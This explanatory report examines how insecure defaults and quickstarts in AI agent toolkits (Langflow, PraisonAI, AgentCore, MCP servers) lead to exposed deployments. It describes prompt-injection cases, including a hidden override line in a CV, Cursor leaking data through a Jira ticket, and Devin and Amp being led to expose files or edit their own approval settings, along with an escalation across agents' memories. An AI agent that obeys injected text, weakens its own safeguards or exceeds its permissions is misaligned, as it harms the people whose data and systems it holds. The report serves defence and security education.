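# Insecure defaults and quickstarts in AI agent toolkits, and who is responsible for the deployments they produce

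## What a quickstart decides for the person who follows it

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works on a task by calling other software, for instance to search the web, read files, query a database or send a message. An agent toolkit is software for building and running agents. LangChain and CrewAI are code libraries, Langflow is a visual builder, and Amazon's AgentCore toolkit deploys a finished agent to the cloud. Other toolkits are servers that make an agent reachable over a network. A toolkit's maintainer is the person, community or company that publishes and updates it, and a deployer is whoever runs a system built with it.

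Most toolkits come with a quickstart, the official shortest path to a working system. It usually opens with a command that installs the software, followed by an example script, often a short one, or a ready-made configuration file. A Docker Compose file describes one or more containers (programs packaged with everything they need to run) so that a single command starts them all. A Helm chart does a similar job for Kubernetes, which many companies use to run containers across a cluster of machines.

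All of these have settings, and any setting the developer doesn't change keeps its default value. An insecure default leaves the system open to attack unless someone changes it. Software is secure by default when its default configuration protects it and weakening that protection takes a deliberate step.

### How a model calls a tool

A language model only produces text, so an agent needs a second program to act on that text. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." OpenAI's *Function calling* illustrates the exchange with a question about the weather in Paris. The application sends the model the question and a description of a tool named `get_weather`. The model replies with a structured request to call `get_weather` with "Paris" as the location. The application runs the function and sends back the result, and the model then writes the answer or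 asks for another tool call.

An agent can do exactly what the program around the model can do. If that program runs with administrator rights, the model's requests do too. The toolkit's maintainers wrote most of that program, and their quickstart configures it.

Many agents find their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic published in November 2024. Monthly downloads of MCP's development kits had passed 400 million by July 2026, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). An agent requests a list of tools from an MCP server and calls the ones it needs. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) distinguishes local servers from remote ones. A local server starts as a child process on the user's own machine, and no other computer can reach it. A remote server is a web service, commonly hosted on a platform such as Vercel or Render, which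 gives it a public web address without requiring a login.

### Eleven lines and six choices

Suppose a developer wants an agent that sorts bug reports, and a toolkit's documentation offers the Docker Compose file below. The developer supplies two keys and runs `docker compose up`. The file is invented, but its settings have counterparts in real products.

```yaml
services:
  agent:
    image: example/agent-server
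    ports: ["8080:8080"]
    environment:
      AUTH_ENABLED: "false"
      TOOLS: "web,files,shell,python"
      CODE_RUNNER: "same_process"
      MODEL_API_KEY: "${MODEL_API_KEY}"
      GITHUB_TOKEN: "${GITHUB_TOKEN}"
      APPROVAL: "never"
```

The agent works within a minute or so. By then, the file's author has also made six decisions that the developer may never have thought about.

The `ports` line sets the address on which the agent listens. A program listening on the loopback address, 127.0.0.1, accepts connections only from the same machine. "8080:8080" gives no address, so Docker uses 0.0.0.0, which means every network interface the machine has. Docker's *Port publishing and mapping* calls this behaviour "insecure by default". Writing `127.0.0.1:8080:8080` would have limited connections to those from the developer's own machine, although in Docker releases before 28.0.0 other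 computers on the same network segment could still connect. Whether a stranger can connect also depends on what is between the machine and the internet. A home router usually blocks incoming connections, but a rented cloud server with a public address may not.

`AUTH_ENABLED` determines who may call the agent. When it is set to "false", the server neither authenticates callers (establishes who they are) nor authorises them (establishes what they may do). The server in PraisonAI, an agent toolkit written in Python, "failed open" in the loose sense many people use, because its check let everyone through when nobody had configured it. MITRE's *Not Failing Securely ('Failing Open')* uses the term only for a product that falls back to a less secure state after an error.

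The Model Context Protocol (MCP) leaves the same choice to whoever builds the server. Its specification has a detailed section on authorisation, based on the OAuth standard for granting limited access, which begins by making authorisation optional. A server that supports authorisation over the web "should" follow the rules, but a server without any login still conforms to the protocol. The July 2026 release tightened the rules but kept them optional. Microsoft notes that the protocol supports authorisation but does not enforce it, and its cloud-security researchers have found remote MCP servers that give access to ticketing systems, HR systems and private code repositories without a login.

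`TOOLS` switches on four tools, two of which can run arbitrary commands. Sorting bug reports needs neither, so both should be off under least privilege, the principle of giving a program only the permissions its task requires. Leaving them on is a risk even behind a login, because of prompt injection. A model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text, and it cannot reliably tell them apart. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the application, and the model may comply. In this kind of attack, called indirect prompt injection, the attacker has no access to the system and only writes text that the system later reads. Anyone who can file a bug report can try it on the invented quickstart.

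David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, doubts that anyone will ever fully prevent the attack, because the model only predicts the next piece of text and does not distinguish data from instructions. Designers should therefore assume the worst case, which David C describes as giving the attacker direct access to the tools. On that view, the `TOOLS` line matters more for the system's safety than the agent's instructions, however carefully they are worded.

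`CODE_RUNNER` runs model-written code in the same process as the server, so that code can read whatever the server can read, including both keys. The alternative is a sandbox, a sealed environment with no access to the server's files or secrets. Some vendors offer one as a service. Anthropic, for example, runs the code for its code-execution tool on its own machines, but an application that uses Anthropic's shell tool must run the commands itself. To include a sandbox, the toolkit's maintainer has to add set-up steps to the quickstart, which is presumably why short examples so often leave one out.

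The two lines with keys let the agent call the model with the developer's paid account and open GitHub with the developer's own token, which probably reaches every repository the developer can reach. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) lists the common faults of this arrangement: the agent, its subprocesses and any other code on the machine can read the credentials, which allow far more access than the task needs and last far longer than necessary. It also cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, of which 88% require credentials. About 53% rely on fixed keys or personal access tokens, and only 8.5% use OAuth. If several people share an agent and the server acts with its own rights instead of those of the person asking, a junior employee can use the agent to get what the company's other systems would refuse.

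Finally, `APPROVAL: "never"` removes the human who might have stopped an action. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) sorts coding agents by their default behavior. Claude Code and Cursor allow common actions and ask about dangerous ones, while Codex and Gemini CLI start out more restrictive. According to the paper, the restrictive start is the safest but requires the most configuration, and users relax it and then forget they did. Even these products become more permissive as approvals accumulate during a session. A safe approval default may therefore weaken with use, unlike a safe listening address.

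Requiring approval can still stop an attack. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes an attack in which a malicious ticket in Jira, a tool for tracking work, led the code editor Cursor to leak sensitive information. The attack worked only if the developer had turned off confirmation for the Jira server or turned on the mode that skips most prompts.

A bad choice for one setting can also undo a safe choice for another. The coding agent Devin came with a tool for making a port public, meant for testing. In an attack the same paper describes, injected text led Devin to start a web server that exposed its whole file system, then use that tool to make the server public. Sourcegraph's Amp could edit its own settings file, so injected text could get it to add commands to the list it ran without approval. A deployer who picked a private address and a strict approval policy could still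 have lost both, because the agent had a tool that could change them.

### What an open port gives away

An attacker can misuse an agent server that has no login without finding a flaw in its software, because the server is built to carry out callers' requests. On an ordinary web page without a login, an attacker would need such a flaw to do more than view the page. Anyone who connects to the server set up by the invented quickstart can ask the agent to run a shell command, and the agent will probably do it.

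The caller gains the use of the agent's tools and, through them, a foothold on the machine's network. The caller may also get the deployer's keys. Microsoft's researchers showed that an anonymous caller could extract the keys to a paid AI service from kagent, a toolkit for running agents on Kubernetes, just by talking to its agent. Each request also uses the model, and the deployer gets the bill. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) describes similar risks for servers that run models themselves, where an intruder can use expensive computing time, copy or corrupt the models and, if the software has a code-execution feature, take over the host. The paper says these risks arise in mundane ways but have severe consequences, which seems right.

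The harm depends on what the agent can do, and one that can only look up the weather exposes its operator to little more than a higher bill. Padilla points out, however, that an attacker doesn't have to guess what an agent can do, because an MCP server without a login gives any caller a machine-readable list of its tools and their parameters.

Microsoft calls the general condition an exploitable misconfiguration. It means public exposure, such as a user interface or programming interface that anyone on the internet can reach, "combined with missing or weak authentication and authorization". Neither an agent with no login that listens only on the loopback address nor a public agent behind a sound login qualifies. The definition covers two of the six choices, address and caller. The other four largely determine how much an intruder gets.

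### Three routes to an insecure system

A deployer can follow the official instructions faithfully and still end up exposed, in one of three ways.

The simplest way a quickstart produces an insecure deployment is through an unsafe default in the software itself. AutoGen Studio, Microsoft's visual builder for agents, ships without authentication, and so does kagent. Neither is reachable from the internet by default, so the deployer has to expose them before the missing authentication becomes an exploitable misconfiguration. The official Helm chart for Mage AI, a platform for data and AI pipelines, used to expose the application to the internet with no login.

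Some official examples override a safe default. *InferD* (Hammouchi and Lenzini, 2026) gives the example of Ollama, a popular program for running models locally. Ollama listens on the loopback address by default, but its documented multi-user configuration sets the address to 0.0.0.0. PraisonAI's deployment settings also default to 127.0.0.1, while its sample file recommends 0.0.0.0 with authentication off. A reviewer who read only the source code would conclude that the address was safe.

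The remaining route is an omission, where the quickstart works and suits a laptop but the documentation leaves out a step that the deployer must take before going public. No line of code or configuration is wrong, so a scanner has nothing to find. The step is easy to miss on the hosting platforms that Padilla describes, because moving an MCP server from a laptop to a public address takes little effort and no part of the process requires a login. Ray, a system for spreading computation over a cluster, is a borderline case. Its documentation does disclose that the dashboard has no authentication and that a firewall must protect it, but the software works just as well for deployers who ignore this. Hammouchi and Lenzini see a pattern in such cases of software that relies on a trusted network and leaves the deployer to provide one.

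The public catalogues of software flaws fit the first route best. A CVE is an entry for one flaw in one product, while MITRE's CWE list classifies types of flaw. Its entry *CWE-1188* covers products initialised with an insecure default that an installer or administrator is expected to change. According to MITRE, developers choose open settings to make the product easy to use out of the box, and assume that the administrator can or should change them.

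A third system, CVSS, scores severity from 0 to 10. For current CVSS versions, the US government's vulnerability database (NVD) labels scores from 7.0 to 8.9 "high" and scores of 9.0 or above "critical". CVSS fits agents awkwardly because the damage depends on what the deployer's agent can do, and no single score can capture that for every deployer. For example, the open-source vulnerability database OSV has two entries on PraisonAI's missing login. *GHSA-6rmh-7xcm-cpxj* (2026), which carries the CWE-1188 label, gives it 7.3, and *PYSEC-2026-465* (2026) gives it 9.8. The entries rate the attack as equally easy but differ on the damage.

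This raises two questions. The first is whether insecure defaults and examples cause insecure deployments, or whether the same people would have opened the same ports anyway. Someone who wants colleagues to use an agent has to make it reachable somehow, so finding 0.0.0.0 in both the quickstart and the running system does not prove that the quickstart caused the exposure. The second question is who is responsible for the insecure deployments. Microsoft describes exploitable misconfigurations as the "user's configuration choices", but its own example of Mage AI does not fit that description well, because the deployer only had to install the official chart, without choosing any settings.

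## Case reports: agent servers that started without a login

Case reports are the most direct evidence that official materials can produce insecure systems. Typically, someone installs the software as shipped and records what a stranger could do with it. Langflow has an unusually long record of such reports because its maintainers kept one insecure default from version 0.5 until October 2026 while fixing a series of related flaws.

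Langflow is an open-source tool for building agents and other workflows by connecting components in a visual editor. Other programs can run these workflows, called "flows", through Langflow's API. IBM handles reports of Langflow's vulnerabilities. Components can contain custom Python code that the server runs, so anyone with full access to the editor can run programs on that machine.

### Langflow's automatic login

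Before version 0.5, Langflow let everyone in without a password. Langflow's *Sign up and Sign in* describes the login that version 0.5 added and the setting that controls it, `LANGFLOW_AUTO_LOGIN`. The setting defaulted to True, so every visitor to the editor still got in without a password and became the superuser, the account with full administrative rights. Deployers who wanted a login page had to set it to False.

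Langflow's maintainers warned users about automatic login. *API keys and authentication*, a later page of Langflow's documentation, starts with a warning never to expose Langflow's ports directly to the internet without turning automatic login off and taking other precautions. *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (The Hacker News, 2026) quotes a description in the code that says the setting "should only be used in development environments". But automatic login was on by default, so it stayed on for users who didn't read the warnings.

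The first serious flaw in this record was in a Langflow endpoint (an address within the API) that checks whether the Python code in a custom component is valid. Before version 1.3.0, the endpoint accepted code from anyone and ran it. Intruder's *CVE-2025-3248* (2025) gives the flaw a severity of 9.8 and dates its publication to 7 April 2025. Since the endpoint itself required no authentication, a deployer who had turned automatic login off was presumably as exposed as one who hadn't.

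Langflow 1.5, released in July 2025, was the first version that could require a key for API requests even when automatic login was on. The maintainers didn't want to break existing workflows, so they added a second variable, `LANGFLOW_SKIP_AUTH_AUTO_LOGIN`, and set it to true by default. With both variables at their defaults, version 1.5 still accepted API requests without a key, as earlier versions had.

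The documentation made this hard to discover. Langflow's *Authentication*, written for version 1.5, stated that most API endpoints required a key even with automatic login on, but Langflow's security policy described the bypass as the default behaviour. The edit that added this description to the policy also corrected a settings table that had listed the bypass as off by default and claimed that setting it to true would enforce authentication. A careful deployer who followed the old table would have kept the bypass on while believing it was off.

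Version 1.6 did turn the bypass off, so API requests needed a key. But automatic login stayed on, and the editor still signed in every visitor as a superuser, who can create API keys. The new requirement therefore did little to stop anyone who could open the editor in a browser. A Docker Compose example in Langflow's documentation shows how to set an API key, but it publishes the port on every network interface ("7860:7860") and doesn't mention automatic login. A deployer who used those lines with a version from this period would have protected the API with a key but left the editor open to anyone who could reach the port.

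The maintainers announced that a future release would turn off automatic login as well. They had also planned to remove the bypass variable in version 1.6, but it is still in the documentation for version 1.13.

### A year-long token for any caller

On 2 July 2026 IBM published two bulletins about what the default allowed. *Unauthenticated Superuser Token Issuance via Auto-Login Endpoint* (2026) covers CVE-2026-9103. The editor signed users in automatically through an endpoint that issued a bearer token, which gives access to whoever presents it. Anyone who could reach the server over the network could request a token, which carried superuser rights for 365 days.

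Langflow's defaults also allowed any website to send requests to the server with a user's credentials attached. IBM warned that this could enable "drive-by token theft", in which someone who can reach a Langflow server visits a malicious web page and a script on that page requests a token from the server. This may weaken even the protection of a loopback address, because the request comes from a browser on the user's own machine.

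The second bulletin, IBM's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution via Auto-Login Bypass and Code Validation* (2026), describes how an attacker could use the token to take control of the host (CVE-2026-9198). The attacker requests a token, which automatic login gives to anyone, and uses it to submit code to the same code-checking endpoint that had caused the problem in 2025. That endpoint now required a login, and the token satisfied the requirement.

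Langflow's code check executed part of the code it was checking. When Python reads a function definition, it evaluates the function's default arguments, annotations and decorators (wrappers that modify the function), even if the function is never called. An attacker could put a command in any of these, and the server would run it. Intruder's *CVE-2026-8481* (2026) treats this half of the problem as a separate flaw, since any user with an account could run commands without a sandbox and with all the privileges of the Langflow process.

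The default had the same effect on a component called the Python Interpreter. Its author meant to restrict which Python libraries it could use, allowing only the mathematics library by default. But Python restores its built-in functions unless a program explicitly removes them. The component didn't remove them, so code run in it could still open files and import other libraries. IBM's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Langflow OSS PythonREPLComponent via Builtins Injection* attributes the flaw's severity to its combination with automatic login. With a working login, mainly people who already had accounts could have exploited it.

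### The password that outlived the setting

Neither bulletin of 2 July lists a workaround, although the flaws depended on a setting that deployers could turn off. Deployers who turned it off faced another problem, because Langflow contained a built-in superuser account with the username "langflow" and the password "langflow". IBM disclosed this on 14 July as CVE-2026-13446.

*Hardcoded Langflow Default Superuser Vulnerability*, in the documentation of the security company Horizon3.ai, explains why Langflow sometimes failed to remove its default superuser account. Langflow created the account under the default setting and was supposed to remove it once the deployer turned off automatic login. The removal failed if the account had a last-login date, which automatic login added during normal use. A deployer who tried Langflow on its defaults and then secured it as instructed could therefore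 have a login page that accepted a publicly known password.

Langflow's earlier documentation recommended setting a username and password to avoid the insecure defaults. But according to IBM's *Langflow is affected by remote code execution, denial of service, path traversal* (2026), the software enforced its built-in credentials at startup regardless of the values operators had set. Careless deployment doesn't seem to explain the whole problem, because this flaw affected operators who had followed the advice.

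Version 1.10.2 fixed the flaw. According to later documentation, Langflow rejects "langflow" as a password and generates an unknown one for the automatic-login account. This stricter setup closed the security hole, but it also meant many deployers had never seen the password to the account that owned their work.

### Incomplete repairs to the MCP endpoints

A Langflow server can offer its flows as tools over MCP. In version 1.5, the MCP endpoints never required authentication, even when the deployer had turned off automatic login, and later attempts to secure them left gaps. IBM's *Langflow is affected by multiple authentication bypass, path traversal, authorization* reported in August 2026 that the function guarding these endpoints required a key in some modes but not in the default mode, "none". If a feature called MCP Composer was on, Langflow treated callers without credentials as the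 superuser. IBM attributes the flaw to an incomplete earlier fix.

On 28 October IBM published bulletin 7294467, which disclosed four more flaws affecting every release from 1.0.0 to 1.12.8. Two scored 9.8 and could be exploited without an account. CVE-2026-93680 let callers bypass authentication, and CVE-2026-110186 let them run arbitrary code. IBM offered no workaround for servers that couldn't upgrade.

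IBM describes one of the four flaws as "an incomplete remediation of an auto-login security control" but doesn't give its CVE number. Cornelißen (2026), in *Langflow*, takes it to be one of the two critical flaws. If that is right, it is most likely CVE-2026-93680, since IBM classifies the other critical flaw as a fault in how Langflow handles generated code.

It is also unclear whether exploiting CVE-2026-93680 required automatic login. A module for Metasploit, a public collection of tools for testing attacks, connects to the MCP endpoint without credentials and lists the available tools, but runs no code. Its author tested it on version 1.8.4 with automatic login on. The Hacker News points out that IBM's bulletin does not specify whether servers with the setting off were vulnerable.

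### Version 1.13.0 and the work of upgrading

Langflow 1.13.0, released on 22 October 2026, six days before the bulletin, turned automatic login off by default. A new server will not start until the deployer sets a superuser password. The release notes list this as the first breaking change (a change that can stop existing installations from working). It applies to the official Python packages, Docker images and tagged source archives. The maintainers make the change in a commit that exists only in releases, so code taken from the development branch presumably still has the old default.

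Upgrading could lock existing users out of their own flows, because the flows belonged to the automatic-login account, whose password was often a generated one that nobody had seen. Langflow's updated documentation says that before upgrading, deployers should back up the database and configuration, look up the account through the API, use an existing administrator session or key to give it a strong password, and check that the password works. Creating a new superuser instead doesn't help, because the flows stay with the old account. Files shared through Langflow's File System component need to be handled separately, because they remain on disk but don't move to the private workspace that users get after signing in.

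A deployer who upgrades without doing this has to turn automatic login back on temporarily, restrict the server to trusted local access, set the password, and then turn automatic login off again. The maintainers warn against deleting the account or the database to get back in. This is a nuisance for someone with one test flow, but it gives a team with many working flows on its server a reason to postpone the upgrade.

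An upgrade can also leave the old access in place. `LANGFLOW_AUTO_LOGIN=true` in an existing configuration file overrides the new default. Turning automatic login off prevents new anonymous sessions but doesn't revoke earlier sessions or API keys. A 365-day token collected in June 2026 might therefore still have worked after the October upgrade, unless the deployer had also replaced the secret that signs the tokens. Cornelißen advises anyone whose server was open to the internet to treat every stored key for models and databases as compromised.

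Version 1.13 keeps some other permissive defaults, including the one that lets any website send requests with a user's credentials. Intruder's *CVE-2026-127067* (2026), published on 3 December, describes a flaw in this version that lets an attacker with an account read or alter other users' data. The account requirement would have offered little protection when Langflow signed in every visitor as a superuser.

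### Which Langflow flaws needed the default

Attackers exploited some flaws that depended on automatic login and others that didn't. At the end of October 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) listed six Langflow flaws in its catalogue of vulnerabilities known to have been exploited. MITRE's record for CVE-2026-9198 (2026) includes CISA's assessment that attackers were actively exploiting the flaw, could automate the attack and gained total control through it. Singapore's cyber agency also issued an alert, *Active exploitation of Critical Vulnerability in IBM Langflow OSS*.

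CrowdSec's *CVE-2026-33497* (2026) describes a different kind of flaw, in the Langflow endpoint that serves profile pictures. With a single request and no credentials, an attacker could read any file that Langflow could open, including the secret used to sign login tokens. The attacker could probably then use that secret to forge a token, so deployments with automatic login turned off were at risk too.

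| Flaw | What it allowed | Did it need automatic login? | Reported attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-3248 | Running code without an account, before 1.3.0 | No | In CISA's catalogue since 5 May 2025 |
| CVE-2026-33497 | Reading files, including the signing secret, before 1.7.1 | No | Attempts from 275 internet addresses, 19–31 August 2026 |
| CVE-2026-9103 | Getting a superuser token, 1.0.0 to 1.10.0 | Yes | As the first step of CVE-2026-9198 |
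| CVE-2026-9198 | Running code with that token, 1.0.0 to 1.10.0 | Yes | In CISA's catalogue since 4 August 2026 |
| CVE-2026-13446 | Signing in with the built-in password, 1.0.0 to 1.10.1 | Its earlier use kept the account alive | None mentioned in IBM's bulletin |
| CVE-2026-93680 | Bypassing authentication, 1.0.0 to 1.12.8 | Unclear | None by 3 November 2026, according to Cornelißen |

If Langflow had required a login by default from version 0.5, the attack behind CVE-2026-9198 would have failed at its first step. This would not have prevented CVE-2025-3248 or CVE-2026-33497, which bypassed the login. The default was one important cause among several of Langflow's security problems.

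Attackers also keep trying old flaws long after a fix is available. Posts from November 2026 that Intruder collects describe an attacker trying CVE-2025-3248, about a year and a half after it was fixed, on a decoy server belonging to the security company VulnCheck. The attacker was apparently looking for keys to AI services. Arghire (2026), in *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability*, reported attacks in September through another flaw, CVE-2026-0768, which also let callers without an account run Python code.

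### PraisonAI: a check that always passed

The fault in PraisonAI (CVE-2026-44338) takes only a few lines to explain. In outline, its server contained this logic:

```python
AUTH_ENABLED = False

def check_auth():
    if not AUTH_ENABLED:
        return True
    # the real check would follow here
```

The first line turns authentication off. The function therefore returns True for every request, as it would for a caller with valid credentials, and the server handles the request. As shipped, the check never rejected a request, though a developer skimming the code might assume that it protected something.

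PraisonAI's deployment settings defaulted to the loopback address, where a missing login does limited harm because only the server's owner can reach the server. The sample deployment file, however, replaced that address with 0.0.0.0 and left authentication off. A deployment that used this sample on a cloud server with a public address and no firewall met Microsoft's definition of an exploitable misconfiguration.

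The first probe aimed at this flaw came 3 hours and 44 minutes after the advisory. Few deployers could have read the advisory and updated in that time, especially if it came out overnight for them. The probe is good evidence that somebody was watching for new advisories, but it came from a scanner that only confirmed that the bypass worked, so it isn't evidence that anyone suffered damage.

The flaw also let a caller do less than Langflow's did. A stranger could start the workflow the deployer had configured but could not choose its input. If the workflow summarised the news, the main loss would be the cost of running the model repeatedly. If it sent emails or changed customer records, the stranger could trigger those actions at will. This helps explain why the two OSV entries on the missing login rate its severity differently.

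### Mage AI, kagent and AutoGen Studio

By default, Mage AI's official Helm chart exposed the application to the internet through a public load balancer, without a login. The application also ran with rights close to those of a cluster administrator, so an intruder could go beyond Mage AI's own data and take over much of what the deploying company ran on the same Kubernetes cluster.

Attackers exploited this configuration, and the maintainers then fixed the chart. This case links an official default to real harm more closely than any other here, because the chart alone created the exposure. The attacks also imply that at least some people had installed the default configuration unchanged, which we cannot infer from the PraisonAI probe.

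A ready-made file can also have its own CVE entry. CVE-2026-77936 concerns the Docker Compose file for Letta, a toolkit for agents that keep a memory between conversations.

AutoGen Studio and kagent also lack a login, but they are less risky than Mage AI's old chart was because they are not public by default. A developer who tries AutoGen Studio on a laptop with the default network settings is in little danger from strangers.

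Still, a private address protects only against people outside the network. An intruder who has broken into another program on a company's cluster may be able to call kagent without a password and extract the same keys that Microsoft's researchers got from it. And if the deployer opens a port so that a colleague can connect from home, people outside the network can get in without a login too.

### From shipped settings to running servers

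Case reports can establish what happens when people deploy a toolkit without changing its defaults. IBM writes that CVE-2026-9198 affected all default deployments where callers could reach the relevant endpoint, and anyone can check this by installing Langflow 1.10.0. The check doesn't require surveying deployers or knowing whether they were careless. PraisonAI's sample file and Mage AI's old chart can be checked in the same way.

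The attack data don't show how many people followed that path. An entry in CISA's catalogue means that attackers have used a flaw, but it doesn't give the number of victims. CrowdSec's 275 addresses belong to the senders of the requests, and one attacker can use many addresses. Hits on a decoy show what attackers are looking for, but not how often they find it. These figures also can't distinguish deployers who never touched the automatic-login setting from those who knowingly left it on for convenience. That would require, at a minimum, counts of exposed servers together with their settings.

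The cases are also a skewed sample of toolkits, because researchers publish advisories about servers that let them in and seldom write about servers that required a password. Half a dozen bad examples therefore don't establish whether most agent toolkits have insecure defaults or only a minority do.

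## Case reports: permissions and tools granted by default

A login controls who can send requests to an agent, but not what the agent reads. If a developer signs in to the hypothetical bug-sorting agent and asks for a summary of the day's reports, any hostile report among them reaches the model through a legitimate session. The tools' permissions then limit the damage, and in many deployments the toolkit's maintainers chose those permissions.

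### The role that AgentCore's launch command created

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is a service for running agents on AWS, Amazon's cloud platform, and its starter toolkit is a command-line program for deploying them. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined the toolkit's `agentcore launch` command. Depending on the developer's configuration, the command created a runtime for the agent, a memory store for its conversations, a repository for the container image with its code, and an execution role.

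On AWS, a program gets its permissions by taking on a role. Each statement in the role's policies lists actions the program may take and the resources they apply to. An asterisk matches any name. Developers could supply their own role with the `--execution-role` option; otherwise, the toolkit generated one. AWS advertises this automatic role creation under the heading "Instant Setup" in *Runtime Permissions*, part of the toolkit's documentation.

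The same page has examples of a wildcard resource and a scoped one. Both of these lines go with permission to download container images:

```
Wildcard: "arn:aws:ecr:region:accountId:repository/*"
Scoped:   "arn:aws:ecr:region:accountId:repository/bedrock-agentcore-your-agent-name"
```

The first line lets an agent download every image in the account's registry for that region, including images unrelated to agents. The second, which AWS recommends for production, lets it download only its own.

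Some wildcards are harmless or unavoidable. Even the tighter role that the toolkit creates for building images has one on the permission to request a registry login token, because that request doesn't concern any particular repository. Elsewhere in its AgentCore documentation, AWS advises using a wildcard only where the deployer intends to allow every resource of that type, and someone who deploys one agent rarely intends to give it access to the code of all the others.

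### How the permissions combined

Unit 42 found that the generated role had wildcards for four types of resource: memory stores, code interpreters, container images and agent runtimes. An agent with this role could read and alter the stored conversations of every other agent in the account. It could also start any other agent, including one with more privileges.

An agent could also gain permissions through code interpreters, which run code for agents. Each interpreter has its own role, so code sent to it runs with the interpreter's permissions instead of the agent's. An attacker who controlled an agent with few permissions could list the interpreters, pick one with a powerful role and run code there.

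The memory permission was less useful alone, because an agent needs a memory store's identifier to open it, and identifiers end in a string that is hard to guess. Unit 42 found the identifier through the image permission. The researchers used an agent's role to get a registry token, downloaded a second agent's image and looked through its files. One of them, `env-output.txt`, contained this line:

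```
BEDROCK_AGENTCORE_MEMORY_ID=ori_agent_01_mem-AsDiQiDikR
```

An attacker with the identifier could copy or rewrite the second agent's conversations. Rewriting them could do lasting harm, since the second agent would later read the attacker's text as part of its own history. A reviewer who considered the two permissions separately might have accepted both, assuming that the identifier was secret and that the images contained only code.

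Unit 42 calls the result "Agent God Mode", which overstates it a little. The wildcard permissions it published cover AgentCore and the image registry. They don't by themselves give access to the account's databases or file storage, although a code interpreter with a powerful role might.

The attack also starts from an agent the attacker already controls. Unit 42's demonstration runs code under the agent's role. Prompt injection gives an attacker this access only if the agent has a tool that can run code or call AWS services. An attacker can't use prompt injection to make a weather agent without such a tool download images, however broad its role, but a flaw in the agent's code could give the attacker the same access. The cloud-security company Mitigant built a repeatable version of the attack, with a malicious agent and a victim in one account, and describes it in *AgentCore or AgentSore*.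 Unit 42 doesn't report any attacks on real customers.

### Amazon's response

Unit 42 reported its findings to AWS on 17 November 2025. AWS replied the next day that it was investigating, asked for more details on 14 December and sent clarifications on 28 January 2026. Unit 42 appears to have published around 9 April 2026, the date of Q-Feeds' summary, *Uncovering vulnerabilities*.

AWS responded by adding a warning to its documentation that described the default roles as "designed for development and testing purposes" and advised customers to write their own policies for production. AWS's security team told Unit 42 that the generated roles "should never be used in a production system".

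The warning helps developers who read it before deploying, but it doesn't change roles that the toolkit has already created. Administrators can easily find these roles because their names start with `AmazonBedrockAgentCoreSDKRuntime-`.

The role also seems broader than necessary. The launch command created the agent's repository and memory store, so it could have written their names into the policy. The toolkit generated a separate role for each agent, whereas a general policy for every customer would need wildcards.

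The execution policy on AWS's permissions page for the toolkit has the wildcard for images but no statements about memories, code interpreters or other agents. Either the page omitted most of the permissions Unit 42 found, or AWS later narrowed the role. An administrator who reviewed only that page could have approved the role without knowing that it gave access to other agents' conversations.

### Does the successor create narrower roles?

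AWS now recommends the AgentCore CLI instead for new projects, and the roles that the CLI generates appear to be narrower. Kashinath (2026) describes their policies as "scoped to the specific resource" in *docs*, a permissions guide written for the CLI's repository in March.

The CLI deploys through CloudFormation, an AWS service that builds infrastructure from a template. CloudFormation uses its own role, which has full administrator rights by default. According to Kashinath, only CloudFormation can take on that role, so an attacker who compromises an agent doesn't get it. Moving the broad rights from the running agent to the deployment step is a real improvement, although the deployment step is now worth attacking. In the guide's public review, which AWS (2026) hosts with the code, one participant wrote, "we really do require some crazy permissions atm". The next changes added an optional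 permission boundary, which limits what a role can do whatever its policies allow.

AWS's main documentation was slower to reflect this. In April 2026, AWS's *IAM Permissions for AgentCore Runtime* still warned that policies created by the CLI gave broad access and were unsuitable for production. The policy below the warning is almost the same as the one developers needed for the starter toolkit, so AWS may have just put the new program's name into the old text. By 3 December the page instead had a warning about the permissions of whoever deploys the agent.

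The December page also has a sample execution role for developers who write their own. It doesn't give access to other agents or their memories, but it keeps the wildcard for container images. Anyone who copies it gives the agent read access to every image in the account for that region, including any secrets developers have left in them.

The sample role also grants `GetWorkloadAccessTokenForUserId`. On the same page, AWS tells customers to deny this permission in production if their application has signed user tokens, because it allows callers to get access tokens for any user ID they supply, without verification.

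AWS publishes a better starting point, the *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Construct Library*. A version from November 2026 creates a role automatically when the developer doesn't provide one. If the developer points it to an image repository, it adds permission for that repository. Access to a language model takes a few more lines of code, and AWS's example names a single model. Kashinath's guide doesn't establish whether the CLI uses this library, but the library shows that automatic roles can be narrow.

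### Approval settings in official examples

A role limits what an agent's tools can do, while an approval setting determines whether a person or a developer-written check can stop a particular call. The default approval setting often differs from the one in the official example, and developers are more likely to copy the example.

The settings below come from the vendors' own documentation rather than from collections of bad examples, which don't show what toolkits ship by default. For instance, OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, deliberately misconfigured the agents in its *Insecure Agent Samples*, which covers LangChain, CrewAI, AutoGen and others.

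| Toolkit and date of documentation | Default | Introductory example |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API, December 2026 | Ask before sharing data with an MCP server | `"require_approval": "never"` |
| OpenAI Agents SDK for JavaScript, March 2026 | `'never'` | Leaves the setting out |
| OpenAI Agents SDK for Python, May 2026 | Probably the API's default | `"require_approval": "never"` |
| Claude Agent SDK, November 2026 | Deny calls that need approval and don't get it | `permission_mode="acceptEdits"` |
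| Google Agent Development Kit, late 2025 | `require_confirmation=False` | Leaves the setting out |

### OpenAI's hosted MCP tools

With OpenAI's hosted MCP tools, OpenAI's servers call a remote MCP server on the developer's behalf. By default, the OpenAI API requires approval before it shares any data with that server. The quickstart turns this off and explains why. Its example connects to OpenAI's own public documentation, which the tools can only read, and the text recommends approvals for sensitive data. The example is reasonable to publish, but a developer could copy it, change the server address, and leave approval off.

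A later example on the same page, which connects the model to the user's Google Calendar, is harder to defend. Approval is again set to "never", and other people can add text to a calendar by sending an invitation, so the agent may read an attacker's instructions along with private appointments. OpenAI's listed calendar tools can only search and read, which limits the harm unless the developer adds a tool that can send data out. OpenAI now classes these connectors as a legacy feature.

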